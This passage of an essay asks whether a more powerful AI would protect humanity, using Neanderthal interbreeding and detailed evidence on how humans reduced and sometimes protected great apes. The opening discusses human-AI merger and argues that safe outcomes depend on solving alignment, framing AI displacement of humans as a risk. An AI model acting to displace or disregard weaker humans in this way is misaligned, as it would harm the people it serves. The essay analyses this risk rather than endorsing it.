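Neanderthals are among our ancestors, but the survival of some of their DNA does not mean that their interests were protected. Natural selection kept the pieces that were useful or harmless to their new carriers and discarded many of the rest. If a Neanderthal hoped her children would be safe, a gene variant in a stranger's immune system 45,000 years later does nothing to fulfill that hope.

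### What merging with AI would have to mean

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics and risks of AI, has drawn a hopeful lesson from the interbreeding. He suggests that humanity's best chance of surviving over periods as long as a billion years may be to merge with AIs, perhaps as the Neanderthals merged with us. No species is likely to stay much the same for that long, so merging may well be better than the alternatives.

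Neanderthal DNA survived through interbreeding, which isn't possible between humans and AI systems. A child whose parents come from different human populations automatically gets half its genes from each parent, however unequal the parents' power. No similar rule would guarantee humans any share in a merger with AI, so someone would have to decide what to carry over from humans.

A merger might mean connecting brains to computers. A person could remain the same individual with the same aims while their brain contributed less and less. If the brain and the machine began with equal capacity and the machine's doubled every year, the brain would supply under 1% of the total after seven years. That need not matter if the person's values still directed the whole, since people can direct tools much stronger than they are. If the machine set the aims, the result would resemble dilution.

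Another possibility is to copy people's minds into software. If a faithful copy counts as the same person, which philosophers dispute, this could preserve individuals much better than interbreeding preserved any Neanderthal. Humanity could also survive in a looser sense, through cultural descendants, if AI inherited human culture by learning from what people have written. But as with genetic descent, this could happen while the people themselves lost everything.

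Unlike Neanderthals, who could not choose which of their genes would last, people planning a merger with AI could try to preserve their memories, relationships, freedoms and right to refuse. But they would need enough control over the AI to make it honour those terms, or an AI that already cared about them. A merger that protects people's interests therefore depends on having solved much of the alignment problem, and the Neanderthal DNA in living people is no reason to expect that to happen by default.

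## How humans reduced the great apes

Unlike the Neanderthals, the great apes are still alive, so researchers can track their numbers. Fewer than a million remain, compared with more than eight billion people, and most of the populations that researchers have surveyed more than once are shrinking. People have reduced them mainly by seeking land, timber, metal or meat in the places where apes live, and rarely as a goal in itself.

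### Counting apes by their nests

Apes are hard to see in dense forest, but every weaned great ape builds a nest of branches or leaves to sleep in, usually a new one each night. Surveyors walk along straight lines and count the nests. They also measure how far each nest is from the line, which lets them estimate how many they are missing. They then convert nests into apes:

*D* = *n* / (*a* × *p* × *r* × *t*)

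*D* is the number of apes per square kilometre, *n* the number of nests, *a* the area searched, *p* the share of apes that build nests, *r* the number of nests each builds per day and *t* the number of days a nest stays visible.

Suppose a team finds 60 nests in 0.6 square kilometres. If 90% of the apes build nests, each builder makes 1.1 a day and nests last 250 days, there are about 0.4 apes per square kilometre. If nests in that forest last only 125 days, there are twice as many apes. Nest lifetimes vary a lot with the type of wood and the rainfall, and measuring them takes months.

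Ape counts have other sources of error. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*, a site-by-site list, notes that gorillas and chimpanzees often share a forest and that surveyors can't always tell which species built a nest. Infants sleep in their mothers' nests, so most counts leave them out. According to *African great ape populations by range country 2000 and most recent estimates*, only the mountain gorilla figures include them.

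Totals can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two. Trends are more reliable, because an error in the assumed nest lifetime distorts early and late counts by the same proportion and cancels out when researchers compare them.

### Species by species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. According to State of the Apes' *Ape Socioecology*, a species can qualify as Critically Endangered by having fewer than 250 mature individuals or by declining more than 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For Endangered, the thresholds are 2,500 and 50%. A numerous species that is declining fast can therefore have a worse status than a rarer one that is stable.

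The Sumatran and Tapanuli figures in the table below come from a 2021–2023 survey. Indonesia released the results in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). The bonobo minimum is from State of the Apes' *Apes Overview*, which also reports that researchers have surveyed only 30% of the species' historic range. The Cross River figure is from Mongabay's *Top 25 most threatened primates highlighted in new report urging action* (2025), and the mountain gorilla total is from Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). Unattributed figures are widely used published estimates.

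| Ape | Latest estimate | Trend | Red List status | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 | Expected to fall by over half, 2003–2078 | Endangered | Hunting |
| Chimpanzee (all subspecies) | Roughly 350,000–450,000 | Expected to fall by over half, 1975–2050 | Endangered | Hunting, habitat loss |
| – Western chimpanzee | About 53,000 | Down 80%, 1990–2014 | Critically Endangered | Habitat loss, hunting |
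| – Central chimpanzee | About 129,000 in 2013 | No clear change, 2005–2013 | Endangered | Hunting, disease |
| Western gorilla (nearly all western lowland gorillas) | About 362,000 in 2013 | Down 2.7% a year, 2005–2013 | Critically Endangered | Hunting, Ebola |
| – Cross River gorilla | About 250 adults | No reliable rate | Critically Endangered | Hunting, habitat loss |
| Eastern gorilla | About 8,000 | Expected to fall by over 80% in three generations from 1994 | Critically Endangered | Hunting |
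| – Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in some 20 years | Critically Endangered | Hunting, much of it around mines |
| – Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s | Endangered | Disease from people |
| Bornean orangutan | About 57,000–105,000 | Down by over 100,000, 1999–2015 | Critically Endangered | Killing, forest clearance |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | Down nearly 20% since 2011 | Critically Endangered | Forest loss and fragmentation |
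| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | About 7% killed by one storm in November 2025 | Critically Endangered | Forest loss |

The eastern gorilla is Critically Endangered. IUCN moved it to that category in 2016, projecting in *Gorilla beringei* that 93% of eastern gorillas would be gone by 2054. IUCN assessed the species again in 2019, and Ordaz-Nemeth and Mizero Bazina (2026), in *The APES Atlas*, cite that assessment from version 2025-2 of the Red List. The Gorilla Organization's *Gorillas stay stable, but remain "Critically-Endangered"* confirms that both gorilla species kept the status after an October update. In September 2026, Levy (2026) reported the status correctly in *The Precarious Existence of Critically Endangered Gorillas*, but Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) called the species Endangered. Mongabay may have meant the mountain gorilla, a subspecies of the eastern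 gorilla that has been listed separately as Endangered since 2018.

### How researchers measured the declines

In 2017 Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues compared nest counts from two different years at each of 20 West African sites, which held about 25,000 of the 35,000 western chimpanzees then thought to remain. Nest numbers had fallen significantly at 12 of the sites. Across all 20, the decline was about 6% a year, or 80% between 1990 and 2014, roughly one chimpanzee generation. The current estimate of 53,000 comes from a 2019 study by Stefanie Heinicke and colleagues, who modelled numbers in areas that nobody had surveyed. Their margin of error runs from about 18,000 to 97,000, and the higher estimate doesn't mean that the population has recovered.

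In 2018, Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that Borneo lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. They combined counts of 36,555 orangutan nests with satellite maps of land use. Numbers fell fastest where companies had cleared the forest, but far more orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, including forest that nobody had logged. Voigt's team considered the losses in standing forest consistent with earlier evidence of widespread killing.

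Estimates for Grauer's gorillas, which live only in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, have changed more. Mongabay's *World's largest gorilla now critically endangered* (2016) reports a 77% fall, from 16,900 in 1994 to fewer than 3,800. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues calculated the lower figure from field surveys and statistical models, with a range of 1,280 to 9,050. Later surveys found more gorillas, many of them outside national parks, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC*. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) now puts the decline at roughly 60%, with fewer than 7,000 left. This is within the earlier range, so the higher number reflects better counting rather than population growth. A 60% loss over 20 years is still about 4.5% a year.

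The largest study covered western lowland gorillas and central chimpanzees. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues (2018) used surveys made at 59 sites between 2003 and 2013 to predict numbers across the whole range. They estimated about 362,000 gorillas, which was more than expected, and 129,000 chimpanzees. Gorillas were declining by 2.7% a year, while chimpanzees showed no significant change. About 80% of both lived outside protected areas. *African great ape populations by range country* adds that the gorillas had probably declined another 13% by the end of 2018. A decline of 2.7% a year comes to 13% over five years, so this figure looks like an extrapolation rather than independent evidence that the decline continued.

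Indonesia's new figure for Sumatran orangutans implies a decline of about 2% a year. The deputy forestry minister blamed fragmented habitat and natural disasters such as the floods of late 2025 (Gunawan, 2026, *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says*). But the survey ended in 2023, so those floods can't have caused the decline it measured.

### What people wanted

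Roads, human population density and national income predict ape numbers across Africa better than ecological factors such as forest cover do, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance*. People harm apes for several reasons, and those reasons affect what we can infer from the record about how a stronger party treats a weaker one.

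Much of the damage comes from people who want the land or what lies beneath it. In the range of the Tapanuli orangutan, small-scale farming and logging account for about 70% of direct forest loss, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026), and a hydroelectric dam and a gold mine are destroying more forest. On Borneo, people often use fire to clear land, and *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (Hanung, 2026) describes orangutans choking in haze from burning forest and peat. A farmer who clears a hectare for oil palm would profit just as much if no orangutan had ever lived there.

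Hunters, by contrast, want the animal itself. Ordaz-Nemeth and Mizero Bazina compiled the threats reported at 70 gorilla sites between 2015 and 2025, and hunting was the most widespread, followed by logging, agriculture and mining. In 2011 Erik Meijaard and colleagues published interviews with nearly 7,000 villagers in Indonesian Borneo, from which they estimated that people there had killed between 750 and 1,800 orangutans in the previous year, most commonly for food. Traders also sell live infants, and hunters often kill the mother to take one. Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth after historic return* (2026) describes Lulingu, a Grauer's gorilla whom traffickers sold before rescuers took her in at 18 months old.

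The demand for meat often results from demand for something else. *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* (Williamson, 2019) describes how armed groups and illegal miners moved into protected forests in eastern Congo during the wars there, and how hunters killed thousands of Grauer's gorillas to feed the miners. The miners came for minerals and would presumably have eaten beef if they could get it. The number of nearby mountain gorillas, which people don't hunt for meat, increased over the same period.

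Disease is the least intentional cause. Apes can catch human respiratory infections, and an official at Uganda's wildlife ministry told Xinhua that disease from people is among the biggest threats to mountain gorillas. In 2008 Sophie Köndgen and colleagues traced fatal outbreaks among chimpanzees in Ivory Coast to human viruses, which had probably come from researchers studying the chimpanzees or from local poachers. The researchers may therefore have harmed the chimpanzees despite good intentions, though their presence also kept poachers away and may have left the chimpanzees better off overall.

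An Ebola outbreak in 2002–2003 killed around 5,000 western lowland gorillas in the Republic of Congo, according to Mongabay. Apes probably catch Ebola mainly from other wild animals, so these deaths might have happened without human involvement. They contributed to the species' Red List status, but they are poor evidence for the displacement argument.

When forests shrink, apes turn to crops, and farmers sometimes kill them to protect a harvest. In 2019 rescuers in Sumatra found an orangutan with 74 air-gun pellets in her body after a conflict with villagers over crops. Protecting crops is the only motive that makes people want apes gone, and even then most farmers would presumably be satisfied if the apes ate somewhere else.

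Climate change is the cause furthest removed from anyone's intentions. In November 2025, Cyclone Senyar brought heavy rain to Sumatra and set off landslides in Batang Toru, the forest where most Tapanuli orangutans live. Researchers used satellite images to map the damage and found that the landslides had destroyed about 8,300 hectares of forest, more than 11% of the area. They combined this with maps of orangutan density and estimated that 58 animals had died, as Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* reports. The estimate will be too high if some orangutans fled in time, and too low if others later starved because the landslides had destroyed their food.

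The storm also killed more than 1,000 people. Earlier human decisions had made the orangutans more exposed to it. They live in these steep highlands, which are not their preferred habitat, because development elsewhere pushed them out. The people who cleared the lowlands, or burned coal on another continent, did so without thinking about landslides in Batang Toru.

The declines in great ape populations are a by-product of human activity. No grower, miner or driver needs there to be fewer apes, and a hunter would be better off with more of them. There is no known campaign to exterminate a great ape species like those governments once ran against wolves. Some individual deaths are deliberate, however. A hunter who shoots a gorilla for meat means to kill it, and on Borneo, deliberate killing may have removed more orangutans than forest clearance did. In all these cases, the apes' own interests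 hardly counted against what people wanted.

### How small losses become a collapse

Orangutans are among the slowest-breeding mammals, with one birth per female about every seven to nine years. A population of 1,000 with 300 adult females, each giving birth every 7.5 years, would have 40 births a year. If 30 orangutans died of natural causes each year, the population would grow by 1% a year.

Suppose that people also kill 3% of the orangutans each year, or 30 in the first year. The population then shrinks by 2% a year, close to the recent rate in Sumatra. It halves in 34 years and falls to about 130 after a century. A villager might see one dead orangutan in a decade and reasonably think that the species is in no danger.

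The outcome is worse if the number killed stays at 30 as the population shrinks, for example because traders pay more for rarer animals. With 1% natural growth, the number of orangutans after *t* years is

3,000 − 2,000 × 1.01<sup>*t*</sup>

This gives a population of 560 after 20 years and zero after 41. The loss speeds up because births fall as the population shrinks, while the same 30 deaths become a larger share of it.

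Faster-breeding animals in the same forest could withstand the same hunting. If 300 wild sows each raised four piglets a year, they would add 1,200 pigs, and the loss of 30 would make almost no difference. Hunters who live mainly on pigs can therefore keep hunting in a forest for decades after they have killed its last ape.

Gorillas breed only a little faster than orangutans. Mountain gorilla females have a baby about every four years, and Re:wild gives an infant mortality of about 35%, so each raises a surviving infant roughly every six years. Because apes breed so slowly, their populations take far longer to recover than to decline. At 1% growth a year, a population that has lost half its members needs about 70 years to replace them. Even with no further losses to people, Tapanuli orangutans growing at that rate would need eight or nine years to replace the 58 that died in one storm.

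### What the apes have kept

For most great apes, the evidence is against premise 2 of the protection argument, whether the premise is about lives, interests or resources. Borneo alone lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years. As for resources, the Senckenberg-led Green Status assessment scores Grauer's gorillas at 15% and mountain gorillas at 25%. A score of 100% would mean healthy populations playing their full ecological role throughout the range they had around the turn of the 19th century. Human capability was also much more clearly responsible than in the Neanderthals' case, since people did most of the damage with guns, chainsaws and roads.

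The premise is closer to true if it means only that the species survive. No great ape species is known to have gone extinct since 1500, the year from which the IUCN counts extinctions. Its list of extinct primates does include a giant lemur from Madagascar and a monkey from Jamaica. Jatna Supriatna, one of the researchers who studied the landslides, refers in Terra Daily to the need to prevent "the first modern extinction of a great ape species". The closest to an exception is a gibbon, one of the smaller apes. In 2018 Samuel Turvey and colleagues described an extinct gibbon species from a skull in a Chinese tomb about 2,300 years old, and suggested that it might have survived into the 18th century.

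All seven species have survived the 500 years in which humans became powerful enough to destroy them, which is a fair reason for optimism. But 500 years is only about 20 ape generations, and much of the measured damage has happened within the last one or two. Biologists recognised the Tapanuli orangutan as a species only in 2017, so a similarly small population could have vanished earlier without anyone recording it. Many local populations have certainly vanished. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates* lists chimpanzees as gone from forests including Oba Hills in Nigeria and Echuya in Uganda, and they have probably disappeared from all of Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo.

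Great apes have also survived for reasons other than human restraint. The largest populations live in vast lowland swamp forests, according to *Ape Socioecology*, which people have found hard to farm or cross. Mountain gorillas are a much better test of what human care can do, because their small range is surrounded by farmland that feeds a dense human population.

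## What protection of the great apes has achieved

The recovery of the mountain gorilla is the best evidence for the protection argument. Mountain gorillas live in two forests in Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fewer than 620 were left in the 1980s, and there are now more than 1,000 because people guarded them and treated their injuries.

But mountain gorillas are only about one in 800 great apes, and they bring in a lot of money. Their recovery supports the protection argument only if people protected them because of human capability or kinship. The fate of other apes shows how far such protection extends.

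### How the mountain gorillas recovered

The gorillas of the Virunga Mountains gained legal protection early. In 1921 an expedition led by the American taxidermist Carl Akeley shot five of them for a New York museum. Akeley then campaigned to save the rest, and in 1925 Belgium, the colonial power, created what is now Virunga National Park.

The parks didn't keep the gorillas safe. In the late 1960s Rwanda cleared about 40% of its part of the protected forest, with European funding, to grow pyrethrum, a natural insecticide. Gorillas also died in poachers' antelope snares, and traffickers killed adults to take their infants. WWF-Canada's *From risk to resilience* reports that the Virunga population fell from 500 to 250 in about 20 years.

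The zoologist Dian Fossey, who began studying the Virunga gorillas in 1967, made their plight widely known. When Rwanda considered turning more of the forest into cattle pasture in the late 1970s, the conservationists Bill Weber and Amy Vedder argued that gorilla tourism would earn more than cattle. Tourism began in 1979, though Fossey disliked it. After her murder in 1985, conservationists worked with local communities to stop habitat loss and poaching and to treat sick gorillas, according to Mongabay's *Mountain gorillas' recovery prompts downlisting to endangered status* (2018).

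The Virunga mountain gorilla population grew from about 250 in 1981 to 380 in 2003 and just over 600 in 2015–2016, even though the region was at war for much of that time. *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy* (Mitani, Abwe and colleagues) reports that the fighting in Rwanda between 1990 and 1994 killed only one mountain gorilla. Both sides stayed away from the gorillas, probably because whoever won would receive the tourism income.

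The Green Status assessment that Senckenberg announced in August 2026 puts the number of mountain gorillas at more than 1,000. The usual figure of 1,063 comes from censuses in 2015 and 2018, so this isn't a new count. Uganda has recently finished another census, and an official told Xinhua that the preliminary data show further growth. The assessment's new contribution is to consider how eastern gorillas would have fared without past conservation and what would happen if conservation stopped. More than 60 experts contributed to or reviewed it, and they concluded that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse.

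### Guarded and unguarded groups

Those scenarios rely on expert judgement, but *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) directly compares two sets of gorillas in the same forest between 1967 and 2008. Some groups were habituated, or used to people. By the end of the study, guards followed each of these groups all day and vets treated life-threatening injuries and illnesses. The other groups were protected only by routine patrols, though these were unusually intensive and removed more than 1,500 snares a year.

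The habituated groups grew by 4.1% a year, after correction for gorillas that moved between them and the other groups, which shrank by 0.7% a year. At those rates, the habituated population would double in 17 years and the other would halve in about a century.

Vets had treated habituated gorillas 112 times, mostly for snare wounds and respiratory disease. If all of them would have died without treatment, growth would have been 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore explains at most 1.9 points of the 4.8-point gap, or 40%. Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to better protection from poachers. They found no sign that food supply or group size explained the difference, and in simulations chance changed growth rates by about 0.4 points.

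The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of protection. Gorillas were not assigned to the two sets at random, so park staff may have habituated groups in safer places. Guards may also have driven poachers towards the unguarded groups. But the habituated groups grew faster in all five intervals between censuses, even though habituation exposes gorillas to human disease.

More recent figures from Virunga National Park, on the Congolese side, show a similar gap. The groups that staff monitor daily are growing by 4.4–4.7% a year and the others by 0.7–0.9%. The monitored groups now have about 265 members and had 111 births and 25 deaths between 2017 and 2026. This implies growth of about 4.5% a year, which fits the park's figure.

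This care takes a lot of labour. In the Virungas, Robbins and colleagues counted more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. Across 450 square kilometres, that is at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas. They don't give a cost, but if we guess that each post costs $5,000–$10,000 a year including equipment, the total is about $3,000–$6,000 per gorilla a year. More than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park.

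### A billion dollars for orangutans

Orangutans have received much more money in total, but they are still declining. *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (Santika, Sherman and colleagues, 2022) estimates that governments, charities, companies and communities spent $870 million on them between 2000 and 2019, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation. Spending averaged $67 million a year in 2015–2019, or very roughly $600–$1,000 per orangutan.

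The chance of finding an orangutan in a given part of their range still fell by about 20%. Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, says in Mongabay's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022) that 100,000 orangutans were lost and that the number would probably have been 135,000 without the spending. On those figures, conservation prevented about a quarter of the losses that would otherwise have occurred, at around $33,000 per orangutan. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the money, and the team estimated missing costs from similar projects. Protecting forest and patrolling it gave the best return.

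The money slowed the decline but did not stop it. An ape population can keep shrinking even as it receives more help every year, if the pressure on its habitat is great enough.

### Trade bans and treaties

Since the 1970s, CITES, the main treaty on trade in wildlife, has banned commercial international trade in wild great apes. Most countries where apes live also forbid killing them. Mitani and colleagues say authorities often enforce these laws poorly, for reasons including corruption, armed conflict and too few staff. Global Financial Integrity's *Illicit Financial Flows and the Illegal Trade in Great Apes* (2018) cites estimates that about 92 chimpanzees, 14 gorillas and 7 bonobos enter the live trade each year.

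Many more apes die than reach a buyer. allAfrica's *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives, but Many Are Endangered* (2025) cites a UN estimate that about 22,000 disappeared from the wild between 2005 and 2011, with hunters mostly killing the adults. It also reports that the CITES secretariat has about $20 million a year to oversee a legal wildlife trade worth $220 billion. The CITES trade ban probably discourages zoos and other legitimate buyers, but it can't do much to stop criminals whom nobody inspects.

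The UN Great Apes Survival Partnership (UN-GRASP), founded in 2001, brings together governments, UN agencies and charities. In 2005 its members aimed to secure the future of every great ape species and subspecies in the wild by 2015, but they clearly missed that goal. Its council held only its third meeting in December 2023. A separate treaty, the Gorilla Agreement, covers gorillas and their habitats. It's hard to show that either the partnership or the treaty has changed ape numbers, although some local projects might not have happened without them.

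### Laboratories and courts

Limits on invasive research are better evidence of moral concern, because they don't generate income from tourism. Britain stopped licensing experiments on great apes in 1997, and New Zealand restricted them in 1999. The European Union banned them in 2010, with narrow exceptions. In the United States, an expert committee concluded in 2011 that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health decided to retire its remaining research chimpanzees.

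Researchers gave up little when experiments on great apes were banned. European laboratories had already stopped them before the EU acted, and American scientists could mostly use other methods. They also continued to experiment on tens of thousands of monkeys a year. The bans show that people will spare apes for the apes' own sake when they lose little by doing so, but not what people would do if an important treatment depended on experiments on chimpanzees.

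Campaigners have also asked courts to treat apes as legal persons, usually through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges unlawful detention.

| Ape | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tommy and Kiko, chimpanzees | New York, 2013–2018 | Lost, mainly because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties |
| Hercules and Leo, chimpanzees | New York, 2015 | Lost, but their owner later sent them to a sanctuary |
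| Sandra, orangutan | Buenos Aires, 2014–2015 | A judge recognised her as a "non-human person"; she moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019 |
| Cecilia, chimpanzee | Mendoza, Argentina, 2016 | Won, and moved to a Brazilian sanctuary in 2017 |

An obvious objection to the reasoning in Tommy's case is that infants can't bear duties either, yet they are legal persons. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, a judge on New York's highest court, agreed that the court should not hear a further appeal but wrote that a chimpanzee is not merely a thing. Voters have been as reluctant as most judges to give apes rights. In a 2022 referendum in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, about three-quarters of voters rejected giving primates a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity.

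The Argentine rulings improved two apes' lives. Courts have not granted similar protections to apes in the wild, where a right to life or territory would restrict farming, mining and logging.

### About a millionth of world output

Nobody seems to have added up what the world spends on great ape conservation, so the orangutan figures are the best starting point. People spent $67 million a year on orangutans, which is about 0.6 millionths of world output (near $110 trillion a year).

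African apes are far more numerous than orangutans, but the available spending figures for them are small. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Great Ape Conservation Fund 2018* reports grants of $4.9 million that year for apes in Africa and Asia, and $5.7 million in matching funds. If total spending on African apes is one to three times the spending on orangutans, the total for all great apes is about $130–$270 million, or 1 to 2.5 millionths of world output. The upper figure is equivalent to about 12 cents a year from a $50,000 income.

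This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Parks protect elephants and water supplies as well as apes, so counting their whole budgets would raise the total. Leaving out money that people spend to earn tourism income would lower it. The estimate also omits the cost of not farming or mining protected land, which might be larger than everything else. Much of that cost falls on poor people nearby. For instance, when Uganda created the national park at Bwindi in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in and around the forest for generations.

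Even so, it would be hard to get the direct spending anywhere near a thousandth of world output. UN agencies thought that $25 million could make a vital difference (UN News, *$25 million needed to save great apes from extinction, UN agencies say*, 2003). Some effective measures are cheaper still. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* notes that many licensed vaccines cost only a few dollars a dose and that one travelling team might vaccinate apes at many sites. The apes' share is small mainly because people have other priorities.

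### Why people protected the apes

Tourism income explains a lot of the mountain gorillas' success. A permit to visit them costs $800 in Uganda, according to Africanews' *Former poachers turn into gorilla conservationists in Uganda* (2025). The Gorilla Organization's *$1,500 per hour* reports that Rwanda raised its price from $750 to $1,500. More than 40,000 tourists visited Bwindi in 2024, and the proceeds could fund Uganda's national park system for a year, a warden says in Goodnet's *The Unexpected Savior of Uganda's Endangered Mountain Gorillas*. If the tourists had all paid $800, the income would have been $32 million. That is about $70,000 for each gorilla in the park, more than ten times the guess above for the cost of guarding one.

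A government that cared only about money would therefore have good reason to protect mountain gorillas. This makes them weaker evidence for the protection argument, because their usefulness might have been enough to save them. But the income from gorillas can't be the whole explanation, because Fossey and Akeley acted before there was much tourism, and Robbins and colleagues note that charities' funding was especially important during wars.

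Tourists pay because gorillas fascinate them. One American visitor told Africanews that the gorillas were "so much like us". Charm also affects which animals get help. HKU's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports that amphibians and chameleons, like many other groups, received little or no conservation funding, despite being among the most threatened. But charm doesn't explain which apes recover. Grauer's gorillas look much like mountain gorillas and live in the same region but have declined steeply.

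National wealth does not explain the mountain gorillas' recovery well either. Tara Stoinski, who heads the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, says in Euronews' *Victory for conservationists as rare mountain gorilla population rises* (2018) that it happened in "recently war-torn and still very poor countries". But their governments could rely on richer foreigners as tourists and donors. Mitani and colleagues say philanthropic foundations provide most of the funding for great ape conservation.

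Santika and colleagues found that the Malaysian state of Sabah spent $676 a year on orangutan conservation per square kilometre of habitat, about eight times as much as Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Orangutan density fell by about 18% in Sabah and 21% in Kalimantan. The margins of error overlap, and different threats in the two places could hide a benefit, but there is no sign that protection increased anywhere near in proportion to spending.

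A few determined people probably mattered a great deal. Without Weber and Vedder, Rwanda might well have chosen the cattle. Pessimists can fairly call this outcome lucky because it depended on a handful of people. Optimists can fairly reply that a society of millions will usually contain a few such people, and that some of them will succeed if they are free to campaign. Only about 250 mountain gorillas were left in the Virungas when people took up their cause, and if that had happened 30 years later, there might have been none left to save.

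Moral concern and fascination seem to have started the effort, and tourism income made it large and durable. Mountain gorillas also had an advantage most apes lack, because a few hundred guards can cover their whole range. Mitani and colleagues expect tourism to fail in many, perhaps most, protected areas, and most great apes live outside protected areas.

### Whether concern grows with capability

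If capability produces care, we would expect people's treatment of apes to have improved as human power grew, and in some ways it has. The first gorilla park was created in 1925, the trade ban followed in the 1970s, and most limits on research date from the last 30 years. A European hunter who could expect admiration for shooting a gorilla in 1900 would risk prison for it today.

But harm grew over the same period, and for most apes it grew faster. Much of the concern also came after the damage, because apes attracted attention once they had become rare. Human power may therefore have led to protection partly by first endangering the apes. Economists have proposed a more hopeful version of this pattern, in which environmental damage rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care. The evidence that forests follow this pattern is mixed, and a rich country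 can reduce damage at home while importing goods from land cleared elsewhere.

Mitani and colleagues say that most demand for the minerals, oil, gas and timber extracted from ape habitats comes from countries without wild apes. The same consumer may donate to an orangutan charity and buy biscuits made with palm oil from former orangutan forest. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law against importing palm oil, timber and some other goods from recently cleared land, but it has delayed the law's start more than once. Rich societies appear to care more about apes than they used to, but not yet enough to give up much for them.

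Average annual spending on orangutans rose from $26 million in 2000–2005 to $67 million in 2015–2019. World output roughly doubled in the same period, so the share spent on orangutans rose only from about 0.7 to 0.8 millionths. After adjusting for inflation, Santika and colleagues found that spending grew by a factor of about 1.3, while world output grew by a factor of about 1.5, which would mean that the share fell. Either way, people became much richer without spending a noticeably larger share on orangutans. Spending on orangutans over 20 years is a small sample, but it is the most direct measurement available, and it does not support the idea that generosity rises with power.

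### Species and individuals

Conservation mostly aims to keep a species in existence, which doesn't always benefit individual apes. A vet who removes a snare helps both the gorilla and its population. But Robbins and colleagues note that vets typically withhold treatment until a condition seems life-threatening, so a gorilla may have to endure a painful injury that it is likely to survive. Vets have good reasons for this, since darting a wild gorilla is risky, but hospitals treat people's painful injuries even when they aren't life-threatening.

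Tourism also puts the population ahead of the individual. Visitors are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, partly to prevent infection. Faunalytics' *Mountain Gorilla Tourism* describes nearly a year of observations of one family in Bwindi, in which tourists spent 60% of their time within three metres of the gorillas. The gorillas get guards in return for putting up with crowds and a higher risk of disease, which may be good for them overall, though they had no say in it.

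Rescue centres put individual animals first, caring for orphaned and injured orangutans, often at great expense. Santika and colleagues found that rescue did much less than habitat protection to sustain wild populations, and Meijaard worries that moving orangutans out of a patch of forest can make it seem not worth saving. People who fund the centres may reasonably answer that they want to help a suffering animal, whether or not that helps the species.

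None of these arrangements gives apes control of their future. A judge decided where Sandra would live. Governments decide how much forest the mountain gorillas may have, and any more land would have to come from farmers. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* warns that the growing population has little room to expand and that its habitat will reach the limit of what it can support.

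Protection can also lapse for reasons unrelated to apes. The White House budget office (OMB) records that the American fund for great apes made no awards in 2023 and four in 2024, compared with 42 projects in 2018.

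## Whether kinship produces care

The spending on orangutans gave little sign that people become more generous as they gain power. Kinship is the other mechanism that could support the protection argument. Animals make sacrifices for their families, but the theory that explains this behaviour gives no reason to expect it between species, or from machines towards people.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. A gene that causes helping can spread if the help goes to others who carry copies of it. On his rule, helping evolves when

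*rB* > *C*

*C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5, first cousins 0.125 and unrelated members of the same population zero.

Suppose a woman gives food to her sister during a famine. The sister raises three more children as a result, and the woman raises one fewer. Since 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1, a gene for this kind of sharing would spread. If she fed a cousin instead, the product would be only 0.375, and the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for the gene to spread. No benefit to a stranger would be large enough, unless the stranger was likely to return the favour.

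The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn raised an objection that now bears his name. As *Washburn's paradox* explains, all members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, so selection ought to favour kindness to everyone. The answer is that *r* measures similarity above the population average:

*r* = (*Q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is how common a gene variant is in the population, and *Q* is how common it is among the recipients of a carrier's help. If a variant makes up 90% of all copies of a gene and a woman inherited it from both parents, each of her sister's copies has a 95% chance of being that variant. This is because half the time the sister's copy comes from the same parental copy as the woman's, and otherwise it is effectively a random draw from the population. So *r* is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the variant made up only 10% of copies, the sister's chance would be 55%, and *r*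 would be 0.45/0.90, which is also 0.5. Genes that everyone shares don't add to *r*, because helping one carrier rather than another can't make a universal gene more common.

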